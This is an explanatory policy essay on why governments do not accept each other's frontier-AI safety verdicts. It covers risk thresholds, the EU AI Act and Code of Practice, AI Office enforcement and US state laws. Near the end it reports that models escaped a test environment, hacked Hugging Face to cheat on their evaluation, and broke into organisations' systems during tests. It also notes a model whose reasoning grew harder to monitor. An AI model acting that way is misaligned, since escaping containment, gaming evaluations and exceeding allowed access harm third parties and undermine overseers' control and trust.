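# Why States Do Not Accept Each Other's AI Safety Verdicts: Different Capability Thresholds and Risk Tolerances

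## What does it mean to accept another state's verdict that an AI model is safe enough?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Governments and developers put such models through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and someone then reaches a verdict on whether the model's risk is acceptable. The European Union, the US federal government, some US states and the developers themselves each have their own test for when a model counts as dangerous and their own limit on how much danger they will accept, and no single authority decides for the world. Because developers offer the same model in many countries at once, states could avoid a lot of duplicated work if one could accept a verdict that another had already reached.

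The case of Claude Fable 5 gives an idea of what accepting another state's verdict would involve. Fable 5 is a public model that the US developer Anthropic built on Mythos 5, a more capable cybersecurity model for selected users. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers described a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

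So from 1 July customers in Europe could use a model that Washington had just cleared. If a European government had wanted to accept the American clearance rather than assess the model itself, what would it have been relying on?

A European government that accepted the US clearance of Anthropic's Fable 5 would have relied largely on a judgment about American security concerns. The administration feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would misuse the models, according to the Reuters report in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It does not seem to have considered whether Fable 5 would create problems for the IT department of a hospital in Lyon, for example. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, as conditions of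 the clearance, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the US government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the limits. The European government would therefore also have relied on promises that Anthropic made to Washington and that Washington can presumably waive.

The EU was also not in a good position to check for itself. The European Commission did not gain the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers until 2 August, a month after Fable 5 returned (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners did (Euronews, 2026, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*).

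### From test data to a verdict

A verdict that an AI model is safe enough is the last of four steps. Testers collect data, infer from it what the model is capable of, and estimate the risk that follows from that capability, and then somebody decides whether the risk is acceptable. A scenario from Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues' *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) helps illustrate these steps. A moderately skilled criminal group attacks small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, using an AI model to harvest email addresses, write the malware and compose convincing phishing messages.

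The test data might be the share of a set of hacking tasks that the model completes. These data are mostly factual, but somebody chose the tasks and decided when to stop testing. Ziosi and colleagues list several shortcomings in testing: testers give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than a real user would have, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the score. More thorough testing costs more money, and deciding how much to spend already requires a judgement about how harmful it would be to miss something.

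The next step is a claim about capability, such as that the model can run most of a ransomware campaign with little human help. This claim always goes beyond the test score, because real campaigns have fuzzy goals and messy targets and the test tasks generally don't. If the model fails the hardest tasks, the burden of proof determines whether that counts as evidence that it lacks the ability or only that nobody has drawn the ability out yet. A government that fears missing a danger will assert the capability on weaker evidence than one that fears holding back a useful product, and neither is making a mistake about the data.

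To get from capability to risk, an analyst has to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Ziosi and colleagues point out that evaluation results alone don't provide these estimates, and they describe a method from Murray and colleagues for producing them. The analyst picks representative attack scenarios, breaks each into a sequence of events, works out how often each event would succeed without AI, uses benchmark scores as rough indicators of how much the model changes those odds, and combines the results into an overall estimate. Researchers have applied the method to nine cybersecurity scenarios. When there are few or no past cases, as with rare and very large harms, analysts may have to ask experts for the numbers.

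Much of this is factual, but the facts differ from country to country, including how many firms lack proper backups and how many criminals attack them. Two careful analysts with identical test data can therefore correctly arrive at different risk estimates for different countries. Values also affect the estimate, through the choice of which harms to count. An estimate that counts deaths and financial losses but leaves out discrimination or damage to privacy reflects a choice that European and American officials may well make differently.

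The last decision, that the risk is acceptable, is openly about values. Behrens and Özcan found in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, weighing the technology's benefits against its possible harm. Companies then have to show that they meet it. The paper found that AI companies, by contrast, mostly govern themselves. Expressing the acceptable level as a number can make the decision look more scientific than it is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* frames the question as "how safe is safe enough?" It summarises an expert discussion that the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that tests frontier models) convened at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. The participants acknowledged that any threshold contains value judgements, and that people who favour numbers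 tend to overlook them.

### Taking the data or taking the verdict

A state can start making its own judgements at any point in this chain. The later it starts, the more of the other state's judgement it accepts.

| What the receiving state accepts | What it still works out for itself | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Capability, risk and acceptability | That the testers were competent and honest, and tested the version now on offer |
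| Claim about capability | Risk and acceptability | Also the foreign burden of proof |
| Estimate of risk | Acceptability | Also the choice of harms, and the assumption that local conditions are similar |
| Verdict | Nothing | Also the other state's view of how much harm is worth bearing, and for what benefit |

Deference here means relying on another authority's verdict without making the judgement afresh (the bottom row). Mutual recognition is an agreement in which each party accepts specified results or decisions of the other. It can involve much less than deference, since the parties may agree to accept only each other's laboratory results. Equivalence is a finding by one state that another's rules, though different, achieve the protection that its own rules require. Trade and aviation offer precedents for both mutual recognition and equivalence.

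In the Fable 5 case, the US government's verdict did not follow from its test data alone. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models, examined Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. This is the developer's account of a government test, so it deserves some caution. By the same account, CAISI also tested the earlier safeguards, which were in place when the department pulled the model, and thought highly of both sets. CAISI's favourable view therefore cannot by itself explain why the department banned the model or why it lifted the ban, and something else must have been decisive.

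Even within the US government, some agencies had concluded in late June that Fable 5 could safely return, while the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had not yet agreed, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). A foreign government that wanted to adopt the American verdict that week would have had no single verdict to adopt.

Test data should be the easiest thing for states to share, because it depends least on any state's politics, but it may be getting harder to obtain. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* noted that officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. If that instruction stands, other states will hear that Washington has cleared a model without seeing what the testers found. They will have only the verdict, which they have less reason to accept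 than the data.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, above which someone must test the model further, add safeguards or perhaps hold it back. Authorities and companies set thresholds in different units.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which duties apply. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. A capability threshold is an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that triggers safeguards once a model has it. A risk threshold sets how likely and how severe a harm can be before the risk is unacceptable. For example, the US aviation authority requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability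 of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

Schuett, Choi and colleagues' *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) is the largest collection of expert opinion on these thresholds. In autumn 2024, 166 experts took part, rating 98 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They largely agreed that nobody should use training compute alone to decide whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20), since compute is a poor proxy for risk. They gave milder support to using it to pick out models that need a closer look (0.68). Compute's one great advantage is that outsiders can count it.

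The experts also agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment (1.22), and agreed just as firmly that reliable methods for estimating risk do not exist (1.23). On whether a company should be barred from deploying a model that exceeds a risk threshold, their score was 0.00, mainly because they did not trust the estimates. This seems like the right answer, because everyone cares about limiting risk but nobody can yet say with confidence whether a model is within a given limit.

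That is the main reason developers rely on capability thresholds instead, though the commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit let them choose either type. An evaluation can at least test for an ability, and a government can repeat the test. The participants in Paris gave two reasons why risk is much harder to estimate: frontier models are new and keep changing, so there are few past incidents to count, and they are general-purpose, so there is no fixed list of things that can go wrong. Some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when people started to discuss thresholds for it.

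Ziosi and colleagues argue that a capability threshold mainly captures the possibility of harm and often leaves out how many people want to cause it and what obstacles they face. Such thresholds also work badly for risks that performance tests do not reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights. A state that cares a great deal about those risks will find little to reuse in a foreign verdict based on capability tests.

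To translate its thresholds into another state's, a state may have to convert between levels of abstraction, which several participants in Paris called a challenge. Going from compute to capability means predicting how capable a given amount of training will make a model, and the answer keeps changing as data improves and methods become more efficient. Going from capability to risk requires the scenarios and local facts described above. The reverse direction is no easier. A government that decided to tolerate a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a thousand deaths would have to work out which score on which biology test corresponds to that risk. Experts from the private sector were about neutral on deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (-0.08), while the other experts were in favour (0.70).

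States may also use the same term to mean different things. Schuett and colleagues define a capability threshold as a set of abilities together with adequate safeguards, and warn that others mean the abilities alone. One authority might report that a model is "below the threshold" because it lacks a dangerous ability. Another might use the same phrase for a model that has the ability but whose safeguards block most attempts to use it. If somebody later finds a way around the safeguards, only the second model becomes dangerous.

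### What a verdict leaves unsaid

Risk tolerance is how much risk a state or company is willing to accept, whether or not it has stated a figure. In nuclear power, for example, the US regulator requires operators to keep the estimated frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the French limit is one in 100,000, according to Behrens and Özcan. A reactor with an estimate of one in 50,000 would pass in the United States and fail in France, even if both regulators agreed on the engineering. British regulators rely less on numbers and ask operators to show, for each site, that the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

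A safety margin is a gap kept between the estimated risk and the limit to allow for error in the estimate. It is easy to confuse with low risk tolerance. A regulator who would accept a risk of one in 10,000, but who suspects that operators' estimates are too low by a factor of ten, will require an estimate of one in 100,000. A regulator who trusts the estimates but tolerates only one in 100,000 will publish the same number. Only the regulator who distrusts the estimates would relax the requirement if they became more accurate.

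Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what is already possible with other available tools and models. The idea is sensible, but the result depends on the baseline, and developers use several: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model, or a competitor's model. A new model may add almost nothing compared with a rival released last month, but a lot compared with the world before such models existed. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each release is only slightly riskier than the one before while the total risk climbs and nobody objects. A state that accepts a foreign finding of "no significant marginal risk" also accepts all the risk already in the foreign baseline.

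Finally, a verdict applies to a model under a release condition, which is the way the developer makes it available: to vetted users, through a public service, or as weights that anyone can download. In late June Washington let more than 100 "trusted" US organisations use Mythos 5 while the general restrictions stayed in place. Washington was judging those organisations as much as the model, so a European government could learn very little from the decision about releasing Mythos 5 to European firms, let alone to the public. Downloadable weights are the most contested condition. Experts outside the private sector tended to want separate thresholds for open models (0.52), while those inside it tended not to (-0.42).

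### Which differences could better measurement settle?

If two governments shared every fact, some of their disagreements would disappear. They would have the same test results, obtained with the same effort, the same scenarios, and the same estimates of how many attackers there are and how well each country could defend itself. They would no longer disagree about prompts, the number of attempts or whether a score means anything outside the laboratory. These disagreements are technical, and joint testing can reduce them. Wide safety margins would probably shrink too. Local exposure would still differ, but each government could understand the other's risk estimate and adjust it.

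Any remaining disagreement would be about what people will accept: which harms count, who may be exposed to them, how much benefit makes up for them, and who has to prove what. Testing cannot settle these questions. Reactors again suggest how long such differences can last. Nuclear regulators have decades of experience and an international agency with common safety standards, which AI lacks, yet those standards still leave specific thresholds to national authorities. The American and French limits still differ tenfold, though some of that gap may reflect margin rather than tolerance.

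The experts in the survey wanted internationally harmonised thresholds (1.14), but this is weaker support for a common limit than it appears, because three in five of those who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain or France, and the question was about a desirable quality in the abstract. The experts are also unlikely to agree on where to set a limit, because they did not agree on how to justify one. When Schuett and colleagues asked what a risk threshold should be based on, expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) received similar, lukewarm support.

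With AI, it is hard to tell why one government is stricter than another. A nuclear regulator sets its limit as a probability, and a foreign colleague can at least ask how much of that limit reflects caution about the estimate. When the limit is instead a description of an ability, and nobody has said what level of harm it represents, an outsider cannot tell whether the stricter government distrusts the tests or is willing to accept less harm.

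## When does EU law see a systemic risk, and who decides that it is acceptable?

EU law sets no numerical limit on acceptable AI risk. The AI Act identifies which models need a serious risk assessment, but the company that built the model decides how much risk is acceptable and whether the model stays within that limit. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can question the company's reasoning, run its own tests on the model and intervene if it finds a breach. A foreign government that wanted to rely on the EU's verdict about a model would therefore usually find only the company's, which the AI Office has on file but may not have examined yet.

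### Which models does the law cover?

Article 3 of the Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which includes the firms that build products on the model. The harm can be to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

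The list of harms is broad, but the conditions are fairly narrow. If a model from 2023 could help with some kind of fraud as well as the newest one can, the fraud is not specific to the most advanced capabilities, so on a strict reading it is not a systemic risk, even if many people lose money. Harm outside Europe does not count either, unless it also affects the EU market, so even a thorough EU assessment might leave out the harms that worry Japan most.

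Nobody can observe these conditions directly in a model, so the Act relies on its compute threshold. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the threshold for ordinary general-purpose models is 10^23 FLOP, and their providers have lighter duties on transparency and copyright. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model above 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of euros, and noted that only a handful of companies were building such models. US state laws set their threshold at 10^26, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the European threshold but not the American one.

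The EU's threshold is still 10^25. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks the passages changed by the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, and the threshold is not among them. The Commission could change the threshold on its own through a delegated act, a form of secondary law, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the technology. It does not seem to have adopted such an act.

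Many have asked the European Commission to raise the compute threshold for systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's AI safety code warned in July 2025, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They had written the code assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it. France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, but to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to an update,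 and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

The longer the 10^25 threshold stays unchanged, the less well it matches the definition it is meant to stand in for. Recital 111 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for thresholds that strongly predict a model's capabilities and the associated systemic risk. A model just above 10^25 was close to the frontier when lawmakers chose the figure. At the end of 2026, the law still presumes that such a model is close to the frontier, although it probably no longer is.

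A provider can contest the presumption. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, so the notice may be due before training has finished. In the notice, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider, and if the Commission is not persuaded, the classification stands. Lawmakers evidently expected few such arguments, but if tens of models now meet the threshold without being near the frontier, the Commission will have to rely heavily on this exception to separate the models that present systemic risk from those that don't.

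The Commission's 2025 guidelines require an argument for exemption under Article 52 to rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). That seems to rule out the argument that good safeguards contain a model's dangerous ability. A foreign government's clearance is not a ground for exemption either. Article 39 of the Act provides for foreign assessment bodies, but as part of the rules on high-risk AI systems.

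The Commission can also classify a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used and the kinds of input and output the model handles (Prighter, *Annex XIII*). Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment, and no single criterion is decisive. This power would matter most if a developer found a way to match the leading models with much less compute. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and only with new, detailed and objective reasons.

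All of this determines only who has to assess and reduce the risk. A model with systemic risk is legal to sell in the EU.

### How does a provider decide that the risk is acceptable?

According to CSET, Article 55 requires the provider of a model in this category to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. None of these duties specifies how much risk may remain.

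The details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that the Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs must write a Safety and Security Framework and apply it to each model before release.

The work starts with a list of risks. Four are compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
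- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The company also has to look for other systemic risks. The Code's examples range from privacy and discrimination to the concentration of power. For each risk, the company describes how the harm could come about, tests the model, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can combine a percentage range with a range of damage in euros, or it can be a single word such as "moderate".

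Measure 4.1 sets out how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and it may add other measures such as risk estimates. The model must not yet have reached at least one of these tiers. For other risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. In either case, it must explain how it uses the tiers or other criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and justify why this method ensures that it is.

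That last requirement is rather circular, because the Code has no independent definition of "acceptable". In the earlier example, a criminal group uses a model to attack small firms with ransomware. One developer might set its critical cyber tier at the ability to write working malware for a moderately skilled user, and another at the ability to run the whole campaign without human help. If each has built a model that can write the malware but not run the campaign, the first developer has to add safeguards or hold its model back, while the second can release its model. Both sets of tiers describe capabilities, are measurable, and could include a tier that the model has not reached. The AI Office could tell the second developer that its justification is weak, but it has no official tier to cite.

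The company must also include a safety margin to allow for three kinds of error. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for example because somebody gives it better tools. The tests may have missed some of what the model can do. Users may find ways around the safeguards. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but does not specify its size. Signatories also accept the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. This should lead to larger margins, but the company again decides how much larger.

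Under Measure 4.2, the company may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable, it must take the necessary steps, which can mean restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it. It then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

The AI Office receives the full framework within five business days of the company confirming it. It also receives a report on each model by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the company has sent an interim version and the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. The report must give a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins, and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company does not have to wait for a reply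 before releasing the model, so people will normally already be using it by the time the AI Office raises any disagreement.

Two details in the Code matter for relations with other states. First, a company may redact parts of its report if national security laws that apply to it require this. An American developer could therefore have to withhold the sections the AI Office would most want to read, perhaps those on cyberattacks or weapons. Second, the company must disclose whether outside input, including from governments, influenced its decision to proceed. If a clearance from the US government helped persuade a company to release a model, the AI Office should learn this from the report, but the company would still have to justify the release by its own criteria.

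### The concession for similar models

The Code relaxes its requirements for models it calls "similarly safe or safer", because repeating the full process for every minor model would be wasteful. For each risk, the company compares the new model with a reference model. It must not foresee any materially different way the harm could occur. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on short benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. The company must also know of no other difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

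The company does not need outside evaluators for a model that qualifies, and it does not have to publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates it would otherwise send the AI Office on its most capable models.

A model can become a reference in two ways. One is to go through the full process, in which the company finds the risks acceptable and the AI Office receives the report, though the Office does not have to agree with it. The other is to have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. Either way, the company must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. An older model can still qualify without anybody having done a full assessment under the Code. As with marginal risk, the models already on sale become the baseline for new ones.

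This is reasonable for a small model that is weaker than one that millions of people have used for a year without incident. A company that loses its reference model also has only six months to find another or do the work it skipped. But the concession is of little use to another government. A company can use a reference model only if it has detailed knowledge of it, which the Code assumes for the company's own models and for models to which it has complete access, including the weights. Companies will therefore mostly compare their new models with their own old ones, and a foreign regulator that accepted the result would be relying on a chain of judgements by a single company.

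### Does it matter that companies set their own limits?

CSET takes a fairly positive view of this arrangement. It acknowledges that providers determine the acceptable level of risk themselves, but considers it critical that they must do so in advance. A company that has written down its tiers cannot quietly raise the level of risk it accepts a week before a launch. That would be an improvement on the practice CSET described in 2025, when hardly any developers had defined an acceptable level of risk and most could decide at the moment of release.

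The Code does, however, let companies change their criteria. They have to update their frameworks as appropriate and review them at least every year after a release. A company whose new model lands slightly above its own limit could raise the limit, record how and why in a changelog, and go ahead. The AI Office would see the change within five business days of the company confirming it and could question it. The advance commitment therefore makes it harder to change a limit unnoticed, but how much harder depends on whether anybody at the AI Office reads the changelog in time and is prepared to object.

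Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because providers still largely decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. The Code requires providers to justify their risk tiers but leaves them some discretion over what justification is adequate.

One of Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's documentation for its GPT-6 Astra model. Astra refuses dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done what was asked. OpenAI took the cautious approach of counting refusals as successes, which assumes that the model had the ability. Another developer could count them as failures and report a less capable model from the same transcripts. Lena objects that OpenAI did not have to present this as a choice about which error to prefer, so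 it looks like a technical detail.

Her second example is harder to deal with. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become more difficult to monitor, but released the model anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Better tests could measure how much harder the monitoring had become, but they could not settle whether OpenAI should have accepted the added difficulty.

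The Code is probably stronger on testing than Lena's criticism suggests. A company's report must explain how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. With that information, a competent official should be able to spot a rule about refusals. She seems to be right about the final judgement, though. The Office can demand more reasons and call them poor. But if a company has followed its own framework and tolerates more risk than the Office would, the Code contains no common limit that the company has exceeded. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, so that the Office could at least compare them across companies.

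Outsiders get less information than the AI Office does. Companies publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A government outside the EU would probably have to ask the developer whether it had left a safety margin and how large it was.

### What about companies that did not sign?

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has the four duties under Article 55 and has to show in some other way that it meets them. Companies that sign get what CSET calls a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act. This reduces paperwork and legal uncertainty. In July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral voiced support for the Code, and Meta announced that it would not sign.

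A company outside the Code has not promised to use measurable tiers, include a safety margin or stop if its own criteria are not met. It could base its assessment on something else. It is less clear how free it is in practice. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, infers from those requests that the Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters "another way". CSET had similarly suggested that the Code would show non-signatories what level of rigour to expect. If so, the Code works as a benchmark for everyone, and by not signing, a company like Meta has mainly given up the presumption in its favour. But the benchmark concerns the quality of the process, so a non-signatory that met it in full would still choose its own acceptable level of risk,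 as the signatories do.

### What can the AI Office do if it disagrees?

Before August 2026, the AI Office relied on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model that spring, while Anthropic was slower with Mythos, and that a Commission spokesperson could only promise to get access "if needed" once the Commission's powers began. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to require access from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is headquartered.

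The Commission's mildest power is to request documents or information from a company under *Article 91* of the AI Act. It can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the company complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, where the member states are represented. *Article 92* also lets the Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, even if it does not suspect a breach. The Office can bring in independent experts for its evaluations.

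*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows the European Commission to ask for the model's weights, the source code and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission may also require the company to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the evaluators. On paper, the AI Office can therefore produce its own test data and does not have to take a developer's or a foreign institute's results on trust.

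Article 93 then lets the Commission request corrective measures and make a company's commitments legally binding. As a last resort, the Commission can impose fines, which according to Stan can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. In urgent cases it can act before opening formal proceedings, and can even keep a model off the market. Such urgent action requires both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the company has infringed the Act.

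Under the second condition, officials in Brussels cannot impose an emergency ban just because they would have tolerated less risk than the company did. They have to argue that the company breached a legal duty, most likely the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. This is easy if the company skipped a test, but much harder if it ran every test, documented everything and reached a conclusion that the officials dislike. The EU's risk tolerance may therefore become clear only gradually, through cases in which the Commission decides that a company's mitigation was not good enough.

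The Commission needs staff to use these powers. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, told an MEP that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a slightly lower number for the unit in late July. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had recommended 100 people for the safety unit and 200 for the whole team implementing the Act. They also urged the Commission to copy the UK's AISI, which recruits from the leading labs, pays technical staff well above normal government rates and hires quickly.

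About 40 people can scrutinise a few companies closely, but they can't re-evaluate every new version of every model above 10^25 FLOP, so for most models the company's own verdict will stand because nobody has had time to check it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter to EU leaders with a similar complaint. Its signatories, including several civil society groups and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

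### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Most of the requests seem to have been about copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that only some developers of the most advanced models had received the safety questions, because the Commission was already in close contact with others. The questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

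Two incidents from the summer then gave the Office more specific questions to ask. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face to cheat on their evaluation. Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission before they told the public.

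The Office judged the two companies' voluntary documents to be insufficient and sent both companies formal requests in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Uuk's newsletter describes further questions that were reported in November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, the problem Lena raised about Astra.

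*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations may follow in December or January. The Commission says it has only sent requests and is still assessing the replies.

The Act may not apply to what happened. Article 3 excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, according to the notes on definitions in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*. The duties under Article 55 begin only when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during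 internal research. The Code would support that view, since its signatories promise to manage risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. But a voluntary code probably cannot bring a model within the Act if the Act excludes it.

Even if the Commission wins that argument, the cases may reveal little about how much risk it will accept. They concern whether two companies properly assessed and contained a danger, and few people would argue that AI models should be allowed to hack other companies during tests. The Commission would face a harder case if it challenged a developer that had tested its model thoroughly and followed its own framework, but released a model the Commission considered too dangerous.

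## Which models and risks do US state and federal rules cover?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. These laws cover fewer models and far fewer harms than the EU AI Act, and like the Act they let developers decide how much risk is acceptable. The federal government has no comparable law. It tests some models by agreement with their developers, and it used export controls to take two models off the market in June 2026, but it does not seem to have published a limit on how much risk a model may pose. As a result, there is usually no official American verdict for a foreign government to rely on.

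### Which models and companies do the state laws cover?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts to train such a model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same threshold.

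Law firms disagree about whether New York's definitions differ from those of the other states. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that New York covers a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million in computing, and that it defines a catastrophe by 100 victims rather than 50. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the definitions in all three states as "materially identical".

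The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* confirms Latham & Watkins's account, with no cost test and a figure of more than fifty people. The other version comes from the original bill, which had a $100 million cost test, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The governor signed that bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the changes on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the earlier article with a new one close to California's.

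All three states then divide developers by revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Smaller ones only have to publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers. A start-up with little revenue that carried out a huge training run would therefore have to report a serious incident, but would not be fined under those clauses if it failed to do so.

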